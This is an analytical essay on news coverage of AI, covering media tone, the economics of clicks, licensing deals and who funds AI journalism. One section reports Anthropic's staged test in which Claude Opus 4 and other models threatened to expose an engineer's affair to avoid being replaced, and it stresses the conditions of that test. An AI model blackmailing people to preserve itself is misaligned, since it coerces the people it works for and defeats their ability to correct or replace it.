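Anthis and colleagues searched more widely, through 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024 and 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. They used software to group related words into topics, which included robot vacuum cleaners, knee surgery, self-driving cars, job losses and existential risk. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals to learn how people use those topics. Newspapers gave relatively more space to the components of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, and Twitter users gave more to issues such as European law. The interviewees had trouble explaining their work to people who had met AI in only one setting, since someone who knows it from cancer treatment has very different ideas about it from someone who knows it from dystopian stories.

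The tone of AI coverage also varies by source. In *AI as We Describe It*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 21,773 items from December 2022 to December 2024 about using large language models, the technology behind chatbots, for health. The items were news articles, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos, and Reddit posts. News was the most negative of the five sources, though close to neutral on average, while YouTube and TikTok were the most positive. The overall tone grew more positive over the two years.

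News articles were also more likely to mention risks than most of the other sources. About 79 percent mentioned risks to the quality of information, such as invented citations, and 62 percent mentioned risks to individuals, such as relying on AI too much. TikTok and Reddit users often discussed chatbots as therapists (27 and 31 percent of items), but only 3 percent of TikTok videos and 6 percent of Reddit posts mentioned what AI might do to the human side of health care. These risk figures are approximate because the model that labelled the items agreed with human readers less closely on risks (0.74). Still, a patient who learns about AI therapy on TikTok will probably hear much less about its risks than one who reads about it in a newspaper.

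Fewer than 3 percent of news articles described how language models generate text, compared with 31 percent of YouTube videos, many of them long tutorials. A reader who doesn't know that a chatbot composes its answers rather than looking them up will find it hard to judge a warning about false answers.

### How much of the coverage concerns extinction?

None of these studies gives a direct figure for extinction coverage, but the data from Allaham and colleagues allow an upper estimate. Their category for AI safety, failures and limitations includes stories about AI wiping out humanity and about chatbots whose safeguards break easily. It appeared in 20 percent of harm-reporting articles in the United States, 21 percent in Israel and less elsewhere. Since 40 percent of all the AI articles reported a harm, the category covers at most about 8 percent of AI articles (0.20 × 0.40). Extinction must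 account for less than that, because many of the articles were about unreliable chatbots.

The estimate has gaps. A story about terrorists using AI to make a deadly virus would count as misuse, even if the reporter raised the possibility of extinction. The sample leaves out paywalled articles, and it ends almost two years before the extinction warnings of September 2026. But the true figure would have to be several times higher than the estimate for extinction to rival jobs, inequality and misuse as a subject.

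Counting articles also gives a magazine cover the same weight as a short item on an inside page. In June 2023 *Time* printed "The End of Humanity" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted. Readers may remember that cover longer than twenty stories about chatbots in banking. Outlets on both sides of politics ran extinction stories. In their coverage of AI safety, though, right-leaning American outlets concentrated on mass harm and loss of control, while left-leaning ones concentrated on weak safeguards.

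Evidence on coverage of AI's products and benefits is patchier. The 2018 British figure of nearly 60 percent for company news is the clearest, but it predates ChatGPT. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) classed 47 percent of 498 Danish articles about AI in companies as positive and 32 percent as neutral, so at most about a fifth were negative. In a study of British headlines from early 2023, just 13 percent concerned helpful or otherwise positive uses of AI. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI alarm, cites that study in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*.

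Those two figures differ mostly because the researchers studied different kinds of coverage. A Danish story about a firm adopting AI is likely to quote the firm, whereas British headline writers in early 2023 were reacting to a startling new chatbot. In a 2020 study described by Allaham and colleagues, Dutch business newspapers were also more favourable to AI than national ones. Executives who read mainly business news may therefore be puzzled by the public's pessimism about AI.

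### Negative and uncritical at the same time

People in the AI industry often complain that news coverage is relentlessly negative and too focused on killer robots. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* records those complaints but argues that journalists are too ready to believe claims about AI.

Both criticisms can be right, because a story can be negative about AI's effects and uncritical about its abilities. If a reporter writes that chatbots will eliminate half of all office jobs within five years, without asking whether chatbots can do those jobs, the story is negative, but it is also good publicity for companies that sell chatbots. In the report's terms, it exaggerates the size of AI's impact and is pessimistic about its goodness. Researchers who score articles only as positive or negative will miss the exaggeration.

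Studies of leading newspapers have found less exaggeration than critics expect. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026) found that three prominent American dailies were generally cautious in tone and paid more attention to everyday uses of AI than to speculation about the future. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. The researchers found less simple hype than they had expected, but they noticed that journalists kept treating the spread of AI as inevitable while leaving open where it would lead. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that inevitability, since they think people and institutions decide how fast a technology spreads.

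These are elite newspapers, whose readers expect caution. Their record is weak evidence about tabloids, local television and websites that rewrite other outlets' stories, where many people get their news.

### Do negative stories get more readers?

Newsrooms have long worked by the saying "if it bleeds, it leads", and the best test of it comes from Upworthy, an American website that specialised in stories people would share. Its staff wrote several headlines for each story and showed them to visitors at random to see which drew the most clicks. In *Negativity drives online news consumption*, Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with about 53,700 headlines and 2.8 million clicks. Comparing headlines for the same story let them separate the effect of the wording from the appeal of the subject.

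In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent and each positive word lowered it by 1 percent. These changes are relative to an average click rate of 1.39 percent, so an extra negative word would add about three clicks for every 10,000 times the headline appeared. That gain is tiny for one story, but an outlet that tests every headline can repeat it thousands of times.

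*Negativity drives online news consumption* also reports that, in the same experiments, words expressing sadness raised the click rate, while words expressing fear lowered it, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The result for fear fits badly with the idea that fear of AI sells. The result for anger was inconclusive. Earlier studies had linked fear and anger to sharing, and the researchers suggest that people may behave differently when they read in private. AI wasn't among the topics they examined, and Upworthy's audience had chosen a site that advertised itself as positive, so the results may not carry over to a 2026 story about superintelligence.

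Sharing seems to favour bad news. Watson, van der Linden and colleagues (2024), in *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media*, matched 95,282 articles from the *Daily Mail*, *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and the *New York Post* with the Facebook and Twitter posts that linked to them. After adjusting for other characteristics of the articles, they found that users shared negative articles 1.91 times as much as others. The increase was 98 percent on Facebook and 34 percent on Twitter. It was larger for the two right-leaning papers than for the two left-leaning ones, but only on Facebook. The researchers suspect that journalists who notice that negative stories are shared more will write more of them, but they didn't test this.

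On news outlets' own Facebook pages, however, negative posts drew 15 percent fewer reactions and 13 percent fewer comments than other posts, and about as many shares. Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025) report this in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, which covers 6.1 million posts published by 97 news organisations in six countries from January 2020 to April 2024. They estimate that about 13 percent of a typical outlet's posts were negative.

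The findings conflict partly because the studies counted different behaviour. A person may click on a grim story, or send it to a friend, without commenting on it publicly. Talaga and colleagues also used software to label whole posts, many of them about sport, weather or celebrities, whereas Robertson and colleagues compared versions of the same headline. Publishers have a small reason to use darker words if they want clicks, but may have a reason to avoid them if they want a lively Facebook page. Bad news therefore pays less reliably than people often assume.

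For AI stories specifically, the evidence is only anecdotal. Weiss-Blatt collected three examples from 2023. Steve Rose of *The Guardian* said in a since-deleted tweet that a piece on worst-case AI scenarios had attracted five times as many readers as its companion on best cases. Ian Hogarth said that an essay warning about "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the *Financial Times* website the day it appeared. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called an account of a disturbing conversation with the company's Bing chatbot one of the most-read stories in the history of *The New York Times*.

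*The Guardian*'s anecdote is the most useful of the three because it compares two similar articles. But one had a headline quoting Yudkowsky about everyone on Earth falling over dead in the same second, and editors may have promoted that article more heavily. Writers also have little reason to announce that a frightening AI story flopped. All three anecdotes date from the months after ChatGPT came out, when nearly any AI story was new.

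In a 2024 essay that Nieman Lab republished, technology journalist Timothy B. Lee recalls that his article about Waymo's safety record drew little attention. Waymo, the driverless taxi company, had reported over 7 million miles with nobody at the wheel and 75 percent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers had on the same roads. Another reporter told Lee that he would write "something short that no one will want to read". Crashes involving driverless cars, meanwhile, get wide coverage even when the car isn't at fault. This contrast supports the view that danger attracts readers, although crashes may also draw more attention because they are events with a place, a victim and often a video, while a safety record is a statistic.

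Publishers could settle the question by running A/B tests like Upworthy's on their AI headlines and releasing the results. Researchers could then see whether headlines with "extinction" get more clicks than those with "jobs" or "cure", and whether any advantage fades as readers become familiar with the subject.

### Few specialists, and plenty of company sources

A story's profit depends on what it costs to make as well as its tone, and Lee argues that shallow stories are cheaper. Few technology reporters have training in computer science, because people who have it can earn more as software engineers. Most readers can't tell whether a story gets the technical details right, so a publication that pays extra for an expert may never earn the money back. The expert may also reduce traffic by rejecting sensational stories that turn out to be wrong.

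The time a story takes to report could matter more to a news site's budget than negative words do, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a reporter costs a website $400 a day, and every thousand views bring in $10 from advertising. A quick story that takes half a day costs $200 and breaks even with 20,000 views. A careful story that takes five days costs $2,000 and needs 200,000 views. Adding one negative word to the quick story's headline would bring in about 460 more views, worth $4.60. Even a fivefold jump in readers, like the one at *The Guardian*, would add only $800, while the quick story costs $1,800 less to report than the careful one.

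Thin staffing can push coverage toward either hype or alarm. A reporter without time to investigate depends on whoever provides a finished story, which could be a company with a product launch or an activist with a warning. Lee says reporters who pitch the next big thing have a reason not to look too hard for flaws, and he admits exaggerating the importance of internet-connected gadgets in an early feature for Vox. He says reporters investigating a large company have a reason to find fault, since a scandal is more compelling than a misunderstanding.

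In 2023, Reuters reported that some OpenAI staff had warned their board about a discovery that could threaten humanity. The discovery was a system called Q* that could solve grade-school maths problems. Lee complains that the article omitted research OpenAI had already published on solving such problems in small steps, which left readers unable to judge whether Q* was a breakthrough. Later systems did become extremely good at mathematics, so the staff had reason to think the work important. The article should still have included the explanation, because readers in 2023 couldn't tell an informed worry from a rumour.

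The Q* story also shows that company sources don't always supply good news, though on average they seem to. *Disappointment or hype?* found that American newspapers took a more positive tone when the only people discussing an AI tool were its developers or sellers. This is the nearest thing to a direct test of source dependence in AI coverage, but it shows only a correlation. Reporters may write warmly because they have heard from nobody else, or they may not call a critic when the subject is a harmless new feature.

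Better sources are hard to find. Lee says that the most knowledgeable people often work for large companies that forbid them to talk to reporters, and that academic computer scientists get little credit from colleagues for being quoted. He wants philanthropists to pay articulate experts to spend a year or two as sources for journalists, and to support reporters directly. But foundations that pay reporters would have their own preferences about coverage.

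Subscriptions are another way to make accuracy profitable. The Information, a business publication about Silicon Valley, charges $399 a year, and Lee's newsletter costs $75. Readers who pay that much and know the subject will notice mistakes. But the most careful coverage then goes to people who already know the most, which could widen the gap between experts and everyone else even if no outlet published anything false.

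### Licences and lawsuits

AI companies also pay publishers directly. In July 2023 the Associated Press agreed to let OpenAI train its models on part of the AP archive, in return for access to OpenAI's technology and expertise. The same month OpenAI gave the American Journalism Project, a charity that supports local news, $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits for OpenAI's tools. CJR's *AI, the media, and the lessons of the past* (2023) compares these deals to earlier programmes in which Facebook and Google each committed more than $250 million to journalism. Meta, Facebook's parent company, had by then wound down most of its funding, and the head of the American Journalism Project conceded that OpenAI could do the same.

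Larger deals followed. News Corp signed one with OpenAI in May 2024 that could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns. *The New York Times* instead sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train their models. It licensed its articles to Amazon in May 2025, while it was still suing the other two companies.

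A publisher that licenses its work to an AI company has a reason to cover that company favourably, particularly when the contract comes up for renewal, while one that is suing has a reason to report the defendant's failures and stress the harm that copying does to writers. These incentives should affect coverage of particular companies more than coverage of AI in general. Comparing *The New York Times*'s stories about OpenAI with its stories about Amazon would therefore reveal more about bias than only counting its gloomy AI stories.

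The two kinds of publisher may also share an interest in making AI look important. A publisher that sells its archive gains if AI companies seem rich and in need of good text, while one that sues them has a stronger case if chatbots can replace its journalism. If these interests affect coverage at all, they could lead the public to expect more change from AI, whatever their effect on opinions about whether that change is good.

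Reporters' interests can differ from their employers'. CJR describes how the owners of the German tabloid *Bild* told staff in 2023 that AI could lead to job cuts, and how managers at G/O Media, which then owned Gizmodo, published error-filled AI-generated articles over their journalists' objections. A journalist who expects AI to take their job may write about automation with real feeling even as their publisher licenses its articles to an AI company.

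No published study seems to test whether licences or lawsuits change AI coverage. The dates of both are public, so a researcher could compare each publisher's stories about OpenAI in the year before and the year after a deal, then subtract the change at publishers that signed nothing. The result would be hard to interpret because publishers choose when to sign. A publisher that has already decided AI is the future may both sign a deal and write more hopefully because of that belief.

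### From a blackmail test to a headline

Careful findings often reach the public without the conditions that qualify them. One example is a safety test that Anthropic described in May 2025. Its researchers gave Claude Opus 4 the role of an assistant at an invented company, with access to emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84 percent of runs when the new system shared its values and was more capable.

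According to Anthropic's document, the 84 percent blackmail rate came from a scenario the researchers had built to give the model only two options, blackmail or accepting its replacement. When they allowed more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. The rate does not measure how often a model in ordinary use would face a choice between only those two options.

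TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". Both articles explained further down that the researchers had left the model few choices, but the headlines left this out. Someone who saw only TechCrunch's headline would reasonably think that engineers had tried to switch off a working product and that it had blackmailed them.

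Lack of space doesn't explain why headlines leave out the test conditions, since "Cornered in a staged test, AI model tried blackmail" has nine words and the BBC's headline has eleven. The research on negative words doesn't explain it either, because "blackmail" appears in every version. To find out whether leaving out the conditions pays, an outlet would have to test the two kinds of headline against each other.

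The blackmail tests are good evidence that models would do harmful things in some situations, even though the company in the original test was invented. Anthropic repeated the test in June 2025 on 16 models from several developers, and many of them also resorted to blackmail at high rates. It added that it had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real use. Readers who dismiss the whole episode as fiction overlook this evidence, while the headlines left out that the setting was fictional.

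News coverage also drops the conditions attached to reassuring findings. Waymo's 75 percent figure compares its cars with human drivers on the same roads, in the places where the company had chosen to operate. A headline saying that driverless cars are 75 percent safer would leave out where the comparison was made and the fact that Waymo published the figures itself. The omission is as serious as in the blackmail headlines, though it would lead readers to worry too little. *The Washington Post* made a related mistake in the alarming direction when it reported a surge in fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot without saying how many miles people had driven with it on.

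### Inferring motive from coverage

Chasing clicks may not fully explain the blackmail headlines, because the BBC ran one as well as TechCrunch. TechCrunch depends on its audience for income, but the BBC gets most of its money from a fee that British households pay. BBC editors still want readers, and they may have imitated other outlets or thought the shorter story was clearer. A researcher who coded both headlines as "alarming, conditions omitted" could not tell these motives apart.

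The counts in this section don't show why outlets cover AI as they do. Right-leaning outlets may stress politically motivated misuse of AI because of their owners, their readers or the sincere beliefs of their staff. Lee offers a similarly ordinary explanation for why technology coverage has grown more negative. When Google and Facebook were start-ups, reporters introduced them to the public. Now that they are giants, reporters mostly write about them when something goes wrong, as they do with oil and drug companies.

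Ryan Heath, then at Axios, told Weiss-Blatt that congratulating a company for achieving great AI holds nobody to account, and that holding people to account is a large part of what news is for. That would give journalists a professional reason to write negative stories even if clicks earned nothing. Heath also said it was no surprise that negative scenarios get more clicks. His answers suggest that professional and commercial motives often favor the same stories, though people aren't always reliable about their own motives, and Weiss-Blatt was gathering material for a book on AI panic.

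Good journalism and profitable journalism can differ when a good story is expensive to report or a true one is dull. Coverage of Anthropic's test would be a useful case to study because every outlet had the same document on the same day. Researchers could collect all the headlines and check whether outlets funded by advertising dropped the test's conditions more often than those funded by subscriptions or public money. If publicly funded outlets such as the BBC dropped them just as often, click revenue would be a poor explanation for the omission.

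## Who funds and owns the outlets that cover AI?

Some of the money behind AI coverage comes from people who want the debate about AI to go a certain way. Foundations that fear an AI catastrophe pay reporters' salaries, OpenAI owns a daily talk show, and technology billionaires own newspapers and magazines. Licensing deals mostly pay publishers for articles they already have, but this money affects which new stories appear and who produces them. A consistent way to judge each case is to ask what the funder or owner could do about coverage they disliked.

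### The Tarbell Center and its donors

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a San Francisco nonprofit that trains reporters to cover AI and pays them to work in other organisations' newsrooms. Cillian Crosson founded it in 2022. Its largest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. According to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risks, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund each gave between $100,000 and $1 million. All three donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. Other donors have no obvious link to the movement, such as the Robert and Virginia Shiller Foundation, which is listed in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell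 Center for AI Journalism*.

Moskovitz signed a 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. He may also have a financial interest in AI, as Freedom Bunker's *Follow The Money* (2026), a hostile account, describes him as one of Anthropic's earliest investors. These two interests don't always favour the same coverage. Stories that frighten people about AI in general could drive customers away from Anthropic, while stories about misconduct at OpenAI might bring it new ones.

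The clearest evidence of what the largest donor wanted is an early grant of $999,000 to the charity that ran the fellowship at the time. The foundation filed the grant under "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction", according to the description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Training for Good*. That goal is quite different from supporting journalism for its own sake.

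The table shows Tarbell's main programmes in 2026. The salaries come from Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* and the grant sizes from Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*.

| Programme | What Tarbell pays | Who edits the work |
|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | A salary of $75,000 to $135,000 | The host newsroom |
| Reporting grant | $1,000 to $20,000 | The outlet that publishes the story |
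| Institutional grant | Usually $50,000 to $500,000 | The newsroom or show that receives it |
| Transformer, a publication about AI | Running costs, mostly with Coefficient Giving's money | Tarbell's own staff |

Fellows train for three months, then spend nine in a newsroom, with a possible extension of a year. Bloomberg, *Time*, *The Guardian*, NBC News and the *Los Angeles Times* have all taken fellows. The yearly intake grew from seven in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

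In October 2026 Tarbell announced new institutional grants, promising newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027, about 25 times what it had committed in grants over the previous four years. The first two recipients were NPR's Power and Influence team ($250,000) and *Machine Gods* ($480,000), a video show that the technology journalists Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make with NPR (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). Tarbell wants reporting on AI companies, lobbying, accidents, jobs, China and AI's "transformative potential".

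Crosson describes two firewalls, one between the donors and Tarbell's work and one between Tarbell and the newsrooms it pays. Tarbell names donors who give more than $10,000 and asks partner newsrooms to disclose its support, but some don't. Briceno reported for Fox News in August 2026 that *Time* and *The Verge* weren't telling readers about the funding (*Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters*).

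### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (October 2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits critical of OpenAI had received subpoenas in the company's court fight with Elon Musk. The nonprofits called the demands overly broad and said they looked like intimidation. The story's reporter was a fellow paid by Tarbell. The Future of Life Institute, which the story mentioned, was helping to fund Tarbell.

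OpenAI complained privately to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the reporting, according to *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025), an article for the news site Semafor. NBC then added a note to the story disclosing the connection. OpenAI declined to comment to Tani on the complaint. People familiar with the arrangements at NBC, Bloomberg and Vox Media, which owns *The Verge*, told him that fellows work under their host's editors and not under Tarbell, but they wouldn't discuss it on the record. Crosson said that Tarbell "never directs coverage, assignments, or angles" and accused OpenAI of attacking independent reporting instead of addressing the findings.

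OpenAI was right that NBC should have told readers about the link, and NBC evidently came to agree. The missing disclosure doesn't make the story false, and the subpoenas existed whoever paid the reporter, but the funding could have influenced which story the reporter pursued. The most useful thing to know would be whether the idea came from the reporter, an editor or one of the nonprofits, but neither NBC nor Tarbell seems to have said.

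Semafor itself took a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025, but ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. Tani thought fellows had produced "legitimately newsworthy scoops", some positive about AI or critical of Anthropic as well as OpenAI. He still advised editors to think twice about taking reporters whose pay comes from an organisation with a point of view.

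### Is choosing the reporter a form of control?

The critics' best argument is that a funder can shape coverage by choosing whom to fund, without interfering in any story. Amuse on X's *The Data Center Fear Factory and the Money That Quietly Runs It*, from a partisan newsletter, calls this "selection power" and compares Tarbell to a rich patron who never tells a painter what to paint but commissions only painters whose work the patron already loves. Its writer applied for a Tarbell grant and noted that the form asks what applicants have published about AI and what they plan to write. The writer argued that a refusal would suggest Tarbell was buying a viewpoint. A refusal would be weak evidence of that, since most funders turn down many applicants and nearly all ask what the money is for. A fairer test would send Tarbell many pairs of equally good proposals, one hopeful about AI and one worried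 in each pair.

Tarbell does get some of this power by interviewing fellowship applicants before newsrooms do, because editors then choose only from people it has approved. Suppose 200 people apply, half of them worried about an AI catastrophe and half not, and Tarbell sends newsrooms 40, of whom 30 are worried. Editors who ignore applicants' opinions will still hire, on average, three worried reporters for every one who isn't, even though the editors control every article.

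Tarbell says it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Its staff may well mean this, but understanding is hard to judge neutrally when experts disagree so much about AI. In an appeal for donations, Tarbell Center (2025) listed journalists' scepticism about transformative AI and its risks among the reasons for poor coverage. It said a key cause of this scepticism was that few journalists had engaged deeply with the evidence. People who believe that will be inclined to think a sceptical applicant hasn't studied the evidence, though some sceptics, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, have. Tarbell also said it wants AI reported with at least as much urgency as climate change. It is therefore trying to change coverage, which it can do without editing articles.

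Still, newsrooms interview the candidates, assign and edit their work, and can send them away. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety group Apollo Research, wrote that Tarbell's reporters had read the papers they asked about, questioned the work critically and made far fewer errors than most journalists. He was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, and a safety researcher might be inclined to like these reporters. But outsiders could check his claim about accuracy by counting errors.

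A newsroom that is short of money is also less free to turn down outside funding. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after its Tarbell fellow had started work on a salary paid by someone else. An editor in that position can reject a bad story but will hesitate to give up a free reporter. The dependence can be temporary. Timothy B. Lee, who had called for philanthropists to support technology reporters, hosted a Tarbell-funded reporter, Kai Williams, and later took over the salary himself, as he told subscribers in Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom*.

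Critics have also tried to show the effect of funding in the articles themselves. The Washington Examiner reviewed the 2025 fellows' work and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most common topics. Fellows also wrote about deepfakes, bias in AI models, cheating and data centres' electricity use. But Allaham and colleagues found that the AI harms news outlets report in general are mostly misuse and harm to society. The Examiner didn't count what other AI reporters wrote, so its review can't show whether the fellows' coverage differs from theirs.

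Freedom Bunker makes a similar inference about coverage of Nvidia. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with someone suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Transformer's editor had called for the resignation three days before it happened, and five of the first 11 episodes of *Machine Gods* covered the affair. *The Wall Street Journal*, whose reporting had helped drive the story, later retreated from key parts of it, which gives some support to the view that the funded outlets overplayed it. But a programme about AI could hardly have ignored the resignation of the industry's most important chip executive. Blaming Tarbell's money would require evidence that similar shows without it gave the story much less time or treated it more carefully. Roose told Semafor in October that Tarbell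 hadn't interfered in editorial decisions when it worked with Newton's earlier publication, Platformer.

### OpenAI's grants to newsrooms

OpenAI's gifts to journalism are on a similar scale. In September 2026 the company pledged another $10 million to a programme set up in 2024 by the Lenfest Institute, the nonprofit owner of *The Philadelphia Inquirer*, with OpenAI and Microsoft. *OpenAI Commits $10 Million to Lenfest AI Program* (Blake, 2026) reports that half is cash and up to half is software credits. The credits probably cost OpenAI less than their face value, and newsrooms learn to use its products by spending them.

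The programme pays for engineers and tools, so it doesn't give OpenAI a say in who reports on AI. Gazetteer SF's *San Francisco Standard is going ‘AI-native’* describes one grant of $150,000, which obliges the *Standard* to share its findings with other news organisations. That condition spreads the technology but places no requirements on coverage. Any effect on coverage would be indirect. A publisher that hopes to win subscribers with an app built on AI has a reason to want the technology to succeed.

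The *San Francisco Standard* and *The Seattle Times* both belong to the Lenfest programme and are among Tarbell's partner newsrooms, so it's hard to argue that funding has put either paper on one side of the AI debate.

### OpenAI buys a talk show

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, the Technology Business Programming Network, a live show that airs for three hours every weekday. Its hosts, John Coogan and Jordi Hays, come from start-ups, not journalism. They chat amiably with technology executives and bang a giant gong to celebrate funding rounds. Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026) counts about 345,000 followers on X and 74,000 subscribers on YouTube. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* puts the average audience at about 70,000 an episode. Even if every viewer were an American adult, the audience would be roughly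 three in every 10,000 American adults. The show matters because founders, investors and executives watch it, so any influence on the wider public would have to come through them.

TBPN made about $5 million from advertising in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* gives a 2026 target of $15 million, while The Decoder gives a forecast of more than $30 million, though both cite *The Wall Street Journal*. TBPN's advertising business is closing under OpenAI. A show with many advertisers can survive offending one of them, but TBPN will depend on OpenAI alone for funding while covering it as one of its main subjects.

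OpenAI (2026) promised that TBPN would keep choosing its guests and making its own editorial decisions. In the same message, Fidji Simo, one of its senior executives, said she wanted to use the team's marketing talent outside the show. She also placed the show under Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs and communications. The Decoder argues that these promises contradict each other, because a company that pays the salaries can replace the staff whenever it likes. Coogan answered that the hosts "can say whatever we want because we're live". Broadcasting live does prevent anyone from approving a script in advance, but OpenAI could still replace the hosts later.

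Many newspapers belong to companies with other businesses, but their editors answer to a publisher who is supposed to look after the newspaper, while Lehane's job is to look after OpenAI.

Funders can choose people whose work they already like, and this applies to TBPN at least as well as to Tarbell. Coogan had known OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, for about 13 years, and Altman had invested in Coogan's first company, the meal-replacement brand Soylent. The show was cheerful about technology long before the sale, and Altman called it his favourite, so OpenAI may never need to change what the hosts say. If unhappy with the coverage, Tarbell could decline to fund a reporter or newsroom again, while OpenAI could dismiss the hosts or close the show.

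OpenAI's ownership may also make the show less useful. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology at the University of Washington, told NPR that an audience may take an outlet less seriously once it looks like a company mouthpiece. Axios asked whether OpenAI's competitors would keep appearing on the show, whose guests before the sale included Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Satya Nadella of Microsoft.

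### Technology owners and investors

Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, owns *The Washington Post*, and Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, owns *Time*. Both companies sell AI. An owner has more formal power than any grant-maker because an owner can hire and fire the editor, but that doesn't show how often owners use their power. Benioff owned *Time* when it ran its 2023 cover about the end of humanity, and Tarbell has since funded several of the magazine's reporters. As a seller of AI software, Benioff had no obvious commercial reason to want that cover. Perhaps he leaves the editors alone, or perhaps a frightening cover was good for the magazine, but one case isn't enough to tell.

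Investors have started publications as well. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, whose co-founder Marc Andreessen dismisses arguments for existential risk, launched a website called Future in 2021 and soon closed it. Michael Moritz, another venture capitalist, provided most of the money for the *San Francisco Standard*. Companies outside AI also fund media. The share-trading app Robinhood launched a media business, Sherwood, in 2023, and in the 1950s General Electric sponsored a television series presented by Ronald Reagan. Future's quick closure suggests that paying for a publication is easier than finding readers for it. OpenAI seems to have reached the same conclusion, since Simo said bringing TBPN in made more sense than trying to recreate it.

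### What researchers know about foundation money

Foundations have spent more than $11 billion on media and journalism projects worldwide since 2009, and researchers disagree about its effects. *Examining the Journalism Philanthropy Model* (Lincoln, 2025) reviews this research. Some studies found that foundations pressed journalists to cover certain stories, or to cover them in particular ways. Others found that journalists push back, and that most funders respect editorial independence, although they define it differently. Much of this evidence comes from interviews, which probably understate interference because funders and the people they fund both have reasons to deny it.

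A funder who never interferes can still affect the news by paying for some topics and not others. The standards of the American trade body for nonprofit newsrooms let donors support coverage of a topic but give them no right to review it. AJI, which publishes the Washington news site NOTUS, has adopted these standards. A funder's influence depends largely on who picks the topic. AP says it starts from its own priorities and then looks for foundations that share them. Tarbell publishes a list of topics and invites newsrooms to apply, so the funder's priorities come first.

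Researchers have also compared foundations with advertisers. Advertisers pay for news mostly to reach customers and may not care what the articles are about as long as people read them. Foundations pay for journalism because of the effect it can have, and they want evidence of that effect. That makes it harder to keep the funder's aims from influencing the reporting, though foundation money also pays for slow investigations that advertising could not.

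The NBC dispute has a close parallel in global health. The Gates Foundation funds journalism about health and development, as well as organisations whose work the journalists cover. Reporters it funded worried that audiences would think them compromised. Coefficient Giving is in the same position on AI. It funds Tarbell and has paid for some of the Forecasting Research Institute's work, so a Tarbell fellow who reports the institute's forecasts shares a funder with the source. Readers would want to know this, though it is no reason to doubt the forecasts, many of which are far from alarming.

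Readers may mind foundation money less than journalists fear. Lincoln cites a survey in which American adults trusted foundation-funded journalism much more than advertising-funded journalism. But Pew Research Center's *Forbes fires top editor over secret payment* reports that 55 percent of Americans think corporations and financial interests influence news organisations a great deal. Funding that readers discover for themselves, as with the undisclosed fellows at *Time* and *The Verge*, probably damages trust more than funding disclosed from the start.

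### How to test whether the money changes the stories

Lincoln found little research on how foundation funding affects news content. There seems to be no published comparison of funded and unfunded AI stories.

The Tarbell fellowship would be fairly easy to study because it places funded reporters alongside unfunded ones, under the same editors, from a known date. Researchers could collect every AI story that the fellows and their colleagues published in the same months, remove the bylines, and ask readers to record whether each story reports harms or benefits, how large an effect it claims, whom it quotes, and whether it includes the conditions attached to a finding. Researchers should also count corrections and compare how the fellows treat OpenAI with how they treat Anthropic.

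If the fellows' stories were gloomier, comparing each fellow's work before and after the training would help show whether Tarbell had changed their writing or only chosen them for it. Following the finalists who reached the newsroom interviews but didn't get a place would also help. If those finalists wrote equally gloomy stories elsewhere, the money would have changed where such stories appear without changing the writers. The outlets' total output matters too, since a fellow may add to the AI coverage or write stories that a staff reporter would have written anyway.

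The main difficulty is that there are few fellows, and stories by the same reporter resemble one another. Sixteen fellows who write 30 AI stories each produce 480 stories. If those stories were independent, they would be enough to measure the share reporting harm to within about four percentage points. If the correlation between stories by the same reporter were only 0.1, the 480 would be equivalent to about 480 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.1), or 123, independent stories, and the margin would be about nine points. Researchers would need several years of fellows to detect anything but a large difference.

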